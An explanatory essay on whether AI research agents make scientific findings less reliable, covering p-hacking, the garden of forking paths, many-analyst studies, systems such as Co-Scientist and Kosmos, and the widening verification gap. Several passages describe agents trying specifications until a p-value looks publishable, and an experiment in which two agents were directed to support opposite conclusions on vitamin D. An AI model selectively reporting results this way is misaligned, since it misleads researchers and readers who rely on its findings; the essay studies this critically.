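# Does speeding up science with AI agents make its findings less reliable?

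## How the same data can support different conclusions

An AI agent is a language model that works step by step towards a goal set by a person, using tools to do things such as write and run code. Agents can now do a large part of empirical research. Given a dataset and a question, an agent can choose an analysis, run it and write the paper. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, put the cost of one such analysis at about $1.68 and the time at roughly 15 minutes.

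Scientists disagree about how the speed of AI agents will affect the reliability of published findings. Much of the disagreement comes from a problem that existed before AI. Researchers can usually analyze a dataset in many reasonable ways, which don't always lead to the same conclusion.

### From dataset to paper

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a typical set-up. The agent is given a hypothesis, the location of a data file and a quantity to estimate, which in one task was the difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned footballers. It has a Python session, a command line and a file editor. Without human intervention, it explores and cleans the data, fits statistical models, reads the output and revises its code. It then delivers a report, the code, an estimate with its margin of error and a verdict on the hypothesis.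 Bertran and colleagues stopped each run after 60 minutes or 250 messages, whichever came first.

The prompt specifies the research question but leaves most of the analysis to the agent, which must decide which people to exclude, how to handle missing answers, which other variables to adjust for, what kind of model to fit and how to calculate the uncertainty. Each of these is an analytical choice, meaning a decision with two or more defensible options. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, give an example from about 30 psychology articles. Researchers who measured reaction times discarded responses that were "too slow", but their cut-offs ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, and none of these is necessarily wrong.

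A specification is one complete set of analysis choices, and it produces one result from the dataset. The analysis space is the set of all defensible specifications for a given dataset and question. It grows quickly with the number of choices, so ten choices with two options each give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, specifications. A paper normally presents only one or a handful of them. Readers can judge whether those are sound, but they cannot see what results the others would have produced.

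### Why repeated testing breaks the p-value

Researchers in many fields judge a result by its p-value. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which gives the American Statistical Association's position, informally defines the p-value as the chance of seeing data at least as extreme as those observed if a particular statistical model were true. That model usually includes a null hypothesis, for instance that a drug has no effect. A small p-value means the data fit the model badly. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it does not measure how large or important an effect is.

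The 5% threshold limits false alarms for a single test. If there is no real effect, a test at this level will still give a significant result one time in twenty. Someone who runs several tests has several chances of a false positive. For k independent tests of true null hypotheses, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

If none of the effects being tested is real, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one result with a p-value below 0.05, and 100 tests have a chance of over 99%. A reader who sees only the one significant result can't tell that a false alarm was likely.

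Different specifications of one analysis are not independent, because they use much the same data. If one gives a false positive, similar ones probably will too. This overlap lowers the figures above, though often by less than one might hope. Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 samples in which no effect existed. In one scenario, a researcher tested two outcome measures with a correlation of 0.5, and then their average. Three independent tests would give at least one false positive 14.3% of the time. The three overlapping tests did so 9.5% of the time, nearly double the nominal 5%.

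Besides choosing among outcomes, the simulated researcher could collect ten more observations per group if the first test wasn't significant, adjust for gender or not, and drop one of three experimental conditions. None of these choices alone raised the false-positive rate above 13%, but all four together raised it to 60.7%. With a stricter significance threshold of 0.01, the combined rate was still 21.5%.

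Simmons and colleagues ran an experiment with 20 students to show how such a result looks in print. Some listened to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" and others to an instrumental track. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, according to their birth dates (p = 0.040). The data were real and the statistical methods legitimate, but the write-up left out the choices the researchers made that had produced the result.

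Trying analyses until one gives a small p-value, and then presenting that one, is called p-hacking. It is a form of selective reporting, which means running several analyses and reporting only those that gave a preferred result, without saying so. Wasserstein and Lazar write that selective reporting makes p-values "essentially uninterpretable". They ask researchers to disclose every analysis they ran and how they chose which to report.

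### The garden of forking paths

A researcher can have the same problem after running only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that this is more common than deliberate searching. An honest analyst looks at the data, makes sensible decisions about what to exclude and compare, and runs a single analysis. Had the data looked different, the same analyst would have made different but equally sensible decisions and run a different analysis.

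Their notation makes the distinction exact. Let y be the data, φ a set of analytical choices and T the resulting test. An analyst who fixes every choice beforehand computes T(y; φ). A p-hacker computes T(y; φⱼ) for many values of j and reports the best. An analyst in the garden of forking paths computes only one test, T(y; φ(y)), but the choices behind it depend on the data. A p-value depends on what would happen across all the datasets chance might have produced, so it is valid only if we know which test the analyst would have run on each of them.

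Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when its questions concern health care or the military. The researcher expects the context to matter. A pattern found only among men would fit that theory, since men might be more ideological, but so would a pattern found only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. The researcher also has to sort people into parties from a seven-point scale and decide what to do with independents. One scientific hypothesis therefore corresponds to many statistical ones, and stating it in advance does little to narrow them down.

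Gelman and Loken find the same problem in published work. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that students could sense the future position of erotic pictures on a screen, but not of other pictures. Critics said that he could have found many other patterns. Bem and two colleagues replied that the hypothesis about erotic pictures came from earlier research, not from searching the data. Gelman and Loken accept this account, but point out that significantly *worse* performance on erotic pictures could also have supported the theory, because arousal might interfere with the supposed ability.

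Gelman and Loken argue that a paper can be criticised for analyses that nobody ran. They grant that this is "somewhat paradoxical", but reply that anyone who uses p-values has already accepted reasoning about data that did not occur. They say multiplicity, the range of analyses that could have been run, is not a huge problem when real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. It does most harm in studies of small effects with noisy measurements.

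Keeping a complete record of the analyses a researcher ran would expose p-hacking but not forking paths, because in that case the record would contain only one analysis. Gelman (2016) made this objection to the American Statistical Association's statement in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, arguing that it is not enough to know how many analyses someone conducted.

### Reproducible, replicable and robust

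People often use "reproducible," "replicable" and "robust" loosely to describe a finding that holds up. A result is reproducible if running the same code on the same data gives it again. It is replicable if new data, collected to test the same claim, give a consistent result. It is robust if it holds under other defensible analytical choices.

A result can be reproducible without being robust. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used agents to re-examine ten published studies, which they kept anonymous. The agents reproduced the original estimates in all ten. One of the studies compared groups that had undergone some change at different times. Its effect kept the same direction in 64% of the specifications judged valid, but kept that direction and was statistically significant in only 10%. The result depended mainly on whether the analysis adjusted for time trends that differed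 between groups, which rerunning the original code would not have revealed. An agent decided which specifications were valid, and a specialist might decide differently and get different percentages.

Robustness has limits of its own. If the data are biased, every defensible analysis of them may agree on the wrong answer.

### What happens when many people analyse the same data

For a long time, the argument that analytical choices can change a study's conclusions rested on simulations and criticism of individual papers. Many-analyst studies provided direct evidence by having independent analysts test the same hypothesis on the same dataset and comparing their results.

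In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) had 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, use the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and 3,147 referees. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency to give dark-skinned players more red cards, and nine did not. The teams expressed their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest.

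That range overstates the disagreement. The two highest estimates had very wide margins of error, and 24 of the 29 were between 1.0 and 1.5. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Much of the split was therefore between teams that called a modest effect significant and teams that found a similar or smaller effect but did not call it significant. Still, someone who read about only one of the 29 papers could have concluded either that referees were biased or that there was no good evidence of bias.

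The teams used 21 different combinations of adjustment variables. They disagreed about whether to adjust for a player's club and league. Some had done so, which may have been why they found nothing significant. But the dataset recorded only the player's current club, and many of the red cards dated from earlier in the player's career. The organisers asked ten teams to rerun their models without these variables and let them decide which version to keep. Neither the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, nor their ratings of each other's work readily explained the differences in results.

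In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) chose a more contested question, whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They gave 161 researchers in 73 teams survey data from 31 countries. All who finished became co-authors whatever they found, which removed the usual incentive to find something striking. The teams also submitted their plans before running their models.

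The teams still disagreed, this time about the direction of the effect. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were indistinguishable from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of them, supported it in 23, and in the other 12 said the data could not test it.

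To find out why the results varied, Breznau and colleagues coded 107 decisions that the teams had made. These decisions and the researchers' characteristics left 95.2% of the variance in the numerical results unexplained. That unexplained variance is not all chance. Even when the organisers generated 2,304 models by computer, varying known decisions, those decisions statistically explained only about 16% of the variance. The effect of one choice seems to depend on the others.

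Breznau and colleagues also found no significant link between researchers' attitudes and their results, though they warned that their conclusions depended on many small analytical decisions. Miao and colleagues later described data that complicate this finding. Among 42 human teams with a stated position on immigration, those opposed to it tended to report that immigration lowers support for welfare, and those in favour tended to report the reverse.

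Finance researchers have developed a measure of this kind of disagreement. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses on the same 720 million trading records from a European stock-index future. A nonstandard error measures how much estimates vary among researchers using the same sample, whereas a standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. They define it as the interquartile range of the teams' estimates (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles), which would be zero if every team analyzed the data the same way.

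One hypothesis concerned whether the market had become more or less efficient, where greater efficiency means less predictable price movements. The median team found that efficiency fell by 1.1% a year. The spread in estimates across teams, called the nonstandard error, was 6.7 percentage points, about twice the usual sampling uncertainty of 3.4 on the same scale. Teams disagreed partly because they used different time scales. Those that compared seconds with minutes tended to find falling efficiency, while some that compared days with months found it rising. Disagreement was smaller for simpler quantities such as a market share. It also shrank by 47% over several rounds in which teams received comments and saw the five best-rated papers, although convergence alone cannot show that the estimates became more accurate.

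These three projects each examined only one dataset, and some of the questions were unusually open to interpretation. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, provides a broader test. It took a random sample of 100 studies from 2009 to 2018 and had at least five analysts reanalyse one claim from each. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same effect size as the original, but 74% reached the same conclusion, while 24% found no effect or were inconclusive and 2% found the opposite effect.

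Menkveld and colleagues estimate that producing this kind of evidence took their project about 27 years of human work. Gao and Xiao ran a similar project with 150 agents in about 25 hours, for $1,558. Agents also make it practical to run a multiverse analysis, which covers many or all defensible specifications and reports the whole spread of results. But the same low price lets one person try a hundred specifications and publish the one with the most convenient result. It also lets many people produce papers faster than anyone can check them or understand what they are based on.

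## The case that agents will make science faster and easier to check

Optimists expect cheap, fast analysis to do science more good than harm. They think agents will let researchers test many more ideas, and that the same low cost that makes doubtful papers easy to produce also makes them easy to check. Kohli (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, calls AI "our newest instrument" in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*. In OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026), Kevin Weil, a vice-president at the company, sees signs that science is entering "a new acceleration phase". AI developers have also produced most of the evidence on speed, so it matters whether a figure comes from a laboratory test, a survey or a developer's own estimate.

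### What laboratory tests have confirmed

Some of the strongest evidence comes from Co-Scientist, a Google system that proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents built on the language model Gemini. One agent generates hypotheses from the scientific literature, another looks for flaws, and a third stages debates between rival hypotheses and ranks them by the outcomes. Other agents revise the top-ranked hypotheses, and the cycle repeats. The hypotheses' ratings rose the longer the system ran, but this shows only that later hypotheses beat earlier ones in the system's own debates.

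Gottweis and colleagues therefore tested some of the ideas in the laboratory. Co-Scientist searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs for new cancer treatments, and oncologists chose five of its suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Three of the five reduced the viability of leukaemia cells in a dish. When the system was limited to drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer, one of three reduced the cells' viability. One type of leukaemia cell was 18 times more sensitive to that drug than the non-leukaemic control cells, but two other types were less sensitive than the controls. Seven drug combinations gave mixed results.

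The leukaemia experiments did not test drugs that specialists had picked unaided, so it is hard to say how good these hit rates are. A project on liver fibrosis, or scarring, did make that comparison. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two drugs from his own reading and experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked scarring and promoted regeneration. This could easily be luck, because if two of the five drugs work, three picked at random have a 30% chance of including both.

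In another case, José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria, but had not yet published the result. Within two days Co-Scientist returned five explanations. It ranked first the team's own explanation, that the DNA picks up tails from different viruses and uses them to enter new hosts. Having that idea at the start would have saved the team years. But Co-Scientist supplied only the hypothesis, and the team needed its experiments to know that it was right.

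### How much of an agent's report is correct

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) tested Kosmos, a system that analyses data as well as proposing ideas. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad objective. It then runs many agents in parallel for up to 12 hours, some analysing the data and others reading papers. It uses a shared summary of their findings to plan each new round. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. It produces three or four reports, and every statement in them links to a paper or to the code behind it.

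Specialists checked 102 statements from three of these reports by searching the literature or analysing the data themselves, without seeing the sources Kosmos had used. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on the literature, but only 57.9% for those that combined the two into an interpretation, which is often the part of a paper that readers remember. Mitchener and colleagues chose three reports they considered representative, so the rates may differ in others.

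They also present seven discoveries, three of which match findings that human researchers had already made and Kosmos had not looked up. One concerned chemical changes in the brains of cooled mice. For the 15 substances that changed most, Kosmos's estimates were almost identical to those of the original researchers. Kosmos also concluded that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the data could not show whether this was true, because they included only the amount of each substance at one moment, not the rate at which the brain made or used it.

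The claims about time are softer. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that one run does 4.1 months of expert work. They assume that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to complete an analysis, and works 174 hours a month. With 1,500 papers and 166 analyses, that gives

(1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2) ÷ 174 ≈ 4.1 months

This figure measures how much work Kosmos does, and a specialist who knew which 50 papers to read might reach the same finding much sooner. When academic groups that worked with Kosmos were asked how long its findings would have taken them, they gave a higher figure, 6.1 months on average, but there were only seven estimates and they varied widely.

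### Tasks completed and hours saved

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents are speeding up the company's own AI research. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The success rate was 79% for monitoring the training of models, but 25% for writing the code that runs them for users. OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

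These are a developer's estimates of its own products, though outside evidence is broadly consistent with them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that tests by METR, an independent evaluator, show fast progress, and that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

For science more broadly, the best evidence so far is a survey of 637 researchers in the US and UK, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). Respondents reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average by using AI, and most of that time went back into research. Many also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and respondents spent substantial time checking what AI produced. The survey covered all kinds of AI, including chatbots and specialised models such as protein-structure predictors, so it does not isolate the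 effect of agents. It also did not time the work with and without AI.

Scientists' expectations for AI go well beyond what has been measured. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, report that 98% of the scientists who answered an OpenAI survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The 250 respondents were imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026). Faster work is also not necessarily better. Aiken (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools, but only 22% of those in the US thought the tools would improve the quality of their work.

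An earlier study of AI and research productivity, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a reason for caution. MIT disowned the study in May 2025, saying it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

### From hours saved to knowledge gained

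Even if scientists estimate their savings correctly, speeding up some tasks speeds up the whole project by less. Suppose that analysis and writing take up 40% of a project and agents make them ten times faster. The project still needs 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 10 = 64% of its former time, so it runs about 1.6 times as fast. Even if analysis and writing took no time, the experiments and other work would still take 60% of the former time. Interviewed by Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu similarly cautions that tasks AI may not yet do well continue to hold discovery back.

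Optimists can reply that agents also improve the choice of which hypotheses to test in the laboratory, which is the slow step. If a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year and one in ten is right, it makes one discovery a year. Raising the success rate to one in five would double that without faster experiments. A growing backlog of untested ideas would then be only a nuisance, as long as the best ones were tested first. Co-Scientist's ranking is meant to identify those ideas, but so far the direct comparison with a specialist's choices covers only five drugs.

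Other questions can be answered with existing data. Analysis takes up most of the work in these studies, so agents can save the most time on them. But their conclusions often depend on choices made in the analysis, so how much knowledge is gained depends on whether the extra findings are reliable.

### How agents could make findings more reliable

An agent's work can be easier to inspect than a person's. Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose every analysis they ran, but people forget what they tried or never write it down. An agent works through text and code, which software can log in full, including the analyses the agent discarded.

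Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill*, had an agent keep its whole project in plain text files, with a history of tasks, decisions and criticisms. The project was about a method for analysing sea-surface temperatures. Before testing whether the method could also make forecasts, the agent set a rule that the method had to beat three simple alternatives. It did not do so at any of the four forecast lengths, from one month to a year, and the paper reports the hypothesis as refuted. Researchers often leave such results unpublished. People stepped in four times to steer the agent.

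Rerunning an agent could reveal the forking paths that Gelman and Loken describe, which a log would not. In a drug trial, for example, a reviewer could shuffle the labels that show which patients received the drug, so that any real effect disappears, then give the shuffled data to a fresh copy of the agent with the same instructions. The reviewer would do this 200 times, with a new shuffle for each run. If adapting the analysis to the data doesn't add false positives, about 5% of the runs should find a significant effect. If 30% do, the original p-value is misleading.

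Miao and colleagues give a price of $1.68 per analysis, so the 200 analyses in this test would cost $336. The margin of error would be about three percentage points if the true rate were 5%. No human analyst could analyse one trial 200 times without remembering earlier attempts. The test assumes that the agent treats shuffled data the same way it treated the real data, and that the same version of the model is still available.

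Agents can also enforce rules on each other. Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, built a laboratory in which agents with different roles studied electron behaviour in diamond. The agent in charge rejected 75 research proposals over about 30 hours. For the one it accepted, the agents fixed their predictions and success criteria before analysing the measurements that would test them.

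The first main run met all ten accuracy criteria, but some control measurements failed, so the agent in charge ruled the result inconclusive. The signal had drifted during the morning, with one jump at about the time someone switched on the room lights. The agents changed the procedure but kept the same criteria, and a new six-hour run passed every test. A researcher eager to publish might have stopped at the first run. However, this is one study, and people built the apparatus and set up the system of mutual criticism.

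### When cheap checking offsets cheap production

Agents will also produce wrong papers, perhaps a great many. Optimists reply that other agents can check them at a similar price by rerunning the code, trying different specifications and looking for errors. Gao and Xiao's re-examination of ten published studies is an early example of such checking.

A simple calculation shows what this answer requires. Let f be the share of new findings that are false and c the share that someone checks. A check catches a share s of false findings and wrongly rejects a share r of true ones. Among the findings that survive, the share that are false is

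f(1 − cs) ÷ [f(1 − cs) + (1 − f)(1 − cr)]

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of new findings are false, and that a check catches 80% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. If every finding is checked, about 8% of the findings that remain are false. Ten times as many findings would not raise this percentage if there were also ten times as many checks. If the number of checks stayed the same, only one finding in ten would be checked, and about 28% of those that remain would be false.

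Much also depends on s, the share of false findings that a check catches. An agent with the same blind spots as the one that wrote the paper will miss many of the paper's errors, and repeating the check ten times will not help much.

### Where a program can check the answer

In mathematics, checking can be nearly perfect. Researchers can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The check takes little effort and works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the claim they meant to prove.

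Selective reporting does no harm when the results are proofs. An agent can try a thousand proofs and publish the only one that works, and the 999 failures give no reason to doubt it. But 999 failed regressions would be a very good reason to doubt one that was published because it alone had a small p-value.

Code has some of the same advantages. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve generates many candidate programs, scores them automatically and uses the best to create the next batch. Google Research's Empirical Research Assistance writes scientific software and has produced new solutions to six benchmark problems in fields from cell biology to neuroscience. A score is weaker evidence than a proof, because a program can do well on a benchmark for reasons that don't carry over to new data. When AlphaEvolve searches for new materials, Google DeepMind treats the highest-scoring ones as candidates that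 someone still has to make and measure.

### What the argument must assume in medicine and social science

A computer can confirm that a medical result follows from the data and code, but it needs more than these to confirm that the measurements were sound or that the treatment works. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

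For example, three of the drugs Co-Scientist suggested for leukaemia worked in the first set of cell experiments. One was binimetinib, which doctors already use against skin cancer. It was effective at very low concentrations in most of the leukaemia cell lines. But in an earlier clinical trial, the drug on its own did little for leukaemia patients who had already had many treatments. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that it may work better in patients who have not yet been treated, but only another trial could show that.

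The argument applies to medicine only if cheap tests on a computer or in a dish predict the results of expensive tests in patients, and if the literature that agents learn from is reasonably sound. Gottweis and colleagues doubt that the literature is always sound, because it contains findings that do not replicate and often leaves out negative results. They warn that careless use of agents could make science less reproducible.

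In social science, a decisive experiment may be impossible. Agents could run thousands of specifications on Breznau and colleagues' immigration data and show which choices turn the effect from negative to positive. To learn whether immigration reduces support for welfare, researchers would also need good reasons to prefer some specifications, or new data that could separate the competing explanations. Agents can find coding mistakes, missing data and results that change under a small adjustment. That claim needs fewer assumptions than saying agents can settle the question, and these problems are worth finding even when the truth remains uncertain.

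Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on an agent for mathematical proofs, calls mathematics "an accelerated testbed for the rest of science". But Google DeepMind acknowledges that in most fields the gap between proposing ideas and testing them is widening. It wants governments to pay for more laboratories, including automated ones, though automation doesn't eliminate the time spent waiting for cells to grow.

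## The case that agents produce findings faster than anyone can test them

An agent can analyse a dataset in minutes, but the experiment that would show whether its finding is true may take months or years. Critics therefore expect untested findings to pile up. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) uses the term "verification gap" for the distance between what science produces and what people can verify. The gap existed before AI. In 2015, a large project replicated only 36% of the psychology studies it repeated. Critics claim that agents will make the gap much wider.

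### Why testing a program is different from reanalysing data

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, begin with agents' success in programming. An agent that writes a program can run it straight away. If the program crashes or fails a test, the agent repairs or discards it. Each round removes some wrong programs, so those that remain are more likely to be right.

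They argue that this does not apply to sciences that study nature. Suppose an agent finds that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression. Vitamin D may protect against depression, depressed people may go outside less and so get less of the sunlight the body needs to make vitamin D, or poor health may cause both low vitamin D and depression. The agent can repeatedly change the exclusions, the model and the adjustment variables, but all three explanations predict much the same correlation. Most of these reanalyses therefore rule out none of them, and some turn up new patterns that also need explaining. A trial that gave vitamin D to randomly chosen people could distinguish between the explanations, because who had more vitamin D would then depend on chance.

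Analysis used to take skilled people's time, which limited how many plausible but untested claims reached reviewers. An agent can keep running analyses at almost no cost until one looks publishable. A small p-value may then seem equivalent to a program passing its tests, even though the agent kept that analysis because of its p-value. Fa and Culjak conclude that agents' findings in the empirical sciences should count as hypotheses, not publishable conclusions, until experiments confirm them. They don't object to agents writing code, searching the literature or suggesting ideas.

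### One survey, two answers about vitamin D

To show how easy it is to get conflicting results, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same data from the 2017–2018 National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a survey based on interviews and examinations of a sample of people in the United States. Both agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex and measured depression with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

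Agent A was told to produce an analysis consistent with a link between higher vitamin D and fewer symptoms, and Agent B to produce one consistent with no link. Neither was allowed to invent results, and both had to list every analytical choice. If the first result didn't support the assigned conclusion, the agent was to try one more defensible specification and report both results.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
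|---|---|---|
| Main analysis set by the instructions | Uses survey weights; adjusts for age, sex, ethnicity, income, education and body mass index, among others | No survey weights; adjusts for age and sex, and optionally ethnicity |
| Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | −0.045 | +0.005 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.068 to −0.023 | −0.050 to +0.060 |
| p-value | 0.0006 | 0.855 |

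The two agents' results are compatible, although papers based on them would seem to contradict each other. Agent B reported its result per 1 nmol/L. When that result is converted to Agent A's scale, B's confidence interval includes A's estimate, so B's analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect that A found. That effect is also tiny. A person with 50 nmol/L more vitamin D would score about 0.2 points lower on the 27-point scale.

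The instructions also caused much of the difference between the agents' conclusions. They prescribed a different specification for each agent, and B's was weak because it left out survey weights, which correct for some groups being more likely to be sampled than others. The demonstration shows how easily someone can get a respectable-looking analysis for either conclusion. With one run per agent, it cannot show how often agents would reach conflicting conclusions without such instructions.

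A trial has tested whether vitamin D prevents depression, which neither agent could do. *Vitamin D as a Lifespan Neuroimmune Signal in Psychiatry*, a review from June 2026, describes VITAL-DEP, which randomly assigned 18,353 adults aged 50 or older to vitamin D or a placebo for a median of 5.3 years. None had relevant symptoms of depression at the start. The number who later developed depression or such symptoms was practically the same in both groups, at 609 with vitamin D and 625 with the placebo.

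The answer may be different for treatment. Ghaemi, Zeraattalab-Motlagh and colleagues (2024) combined 31 trials in *The effect of vitamin D supplementation on depression* and found that supplements eased symptoms in trials of up to 24 weeks but had no significant effect in longer ones. They rated 14 of the 31 trials as having a high risk of bias, so experimental results need checking too.

### What share of positive findings is true

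A short calculation shows why hidden searching matters so much. Fa and Culjak cite John Ioannidis, who made this kind of argument famous in 2005 with an article called "Why most published research findings are false". The share of positive findings that are true is

(prior × power) ÷ [prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate]

Here the prior is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Power is the chance that a study detects a real effect, and the false-positive rate is the chance that a study reports an effect when there is none.

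Suppose agents test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true (a prior of 0.1). With a power of 0.8, the agents detect 80 of the true ones. With a false-positive rate of 0.05, they also report 45 of the 900 false ones as true, so 64% of their 125 positive findings are true. If the agents try several specifications and report the best, the false-positive rate might rise to 0.30. They would then report 270 false hypotheses as true, and only about 23% of their positive findings would be true.

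A rate of 0.30 is plausible, since four ordinary choices produced a rate of 60.7% in the simulations by Simmons and colleagues. Searching would also detect more of the real effects, but even if the agents found all 100, the share would rise only to 27%.

Producing more findings than scientists can retest leaves more false ones uncorrected, even if the share that are true stays the same. Suppose the agents test 10,000 hypotheses at the original false-positive rate of 0.05. They report 800 true findings and 450 false ones, so 64% are still true. Suppose also that other scientists have time to retest 50 findings, chosen at random, and never make a mistake. Among the earlier 125 findings, they would catch about 18 of the 45 false ones and leave 27. Among 1,250, they would still catch about 18 but leave 432.

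Science would also have ten times as many true findings. That would be worth the errors if a quick laboratory test then weeded them out. But if doctors or governments acted on the findings directly, 432 undetected errors could do a lot of harm.

### Are the checkers already falling behind?

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, report that their agents produced findings faster than they could check them. They gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field, mostly in optimisation theory and physical science, and told them to make progress, but supplied no ideas. Within a few weeks the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers and proposals for 8 experimental programmes. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. Reviewing all 53 items would take one person about 160 working days at three days each, and Gusev and Bernal Neira think a careful check would take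 longer.

They found no major scientific error in the part of the output they had checked, which makes the backlog harder to dismiss. They write, "Noise could be ignored, but this output merits review."

Journals are under similar pressure. According to figures collected in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), submissions to Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and those to Springer Nature rose by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. In one large submission system, invitations to review more than doubled over eight years, while the share reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. If the two changes cover roughly the same period, editors sent twice as many invitations to get about the same number of reviews, or slightly more.

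The number of reviewers can grow too. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, when it had more than 20,000 reviewers. Much of the growth in submissions came before agents could write papers. But *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*, reports that human checks of AI-generated papers now create bottlenecks and make publishing slower and more expensive.

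Forecasts of how far the gap will widen are much shakier. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* suggests that it could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. That estimate assumes that the length of the tasks agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, while people's capacity to check findings stays constant. But task length does not measure how many findings agents produce, and the forecast leaves out checking by agents.

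### How output could grow while progress slows

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the rate of publication rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet progress seems to have stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox. They compare using AI to produce more papers to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the traffic jam.

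Progress is hard to measure, and the available signs are imperfect. Scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite enormous growth in funding and staff. In 1970, about 90% of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize had appeared in the previous 20 years. By 2015 the figure was 50%. This could mean that great discoveries have become rarer, or only that committees take longer to recognise them. Another measure, based on citations, classes AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, as not disruptive.

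More papers could slow progress because researchers can read only so many a year. When too many appear, researchers fall back on well-known work, and an unusual idea has less chance of being noticed. Universities also reward people for the number of papers they publish, which favours safe projects over risky ones that might yield a single paper after years of work. Agents would make it easier to pursue a high paper count.

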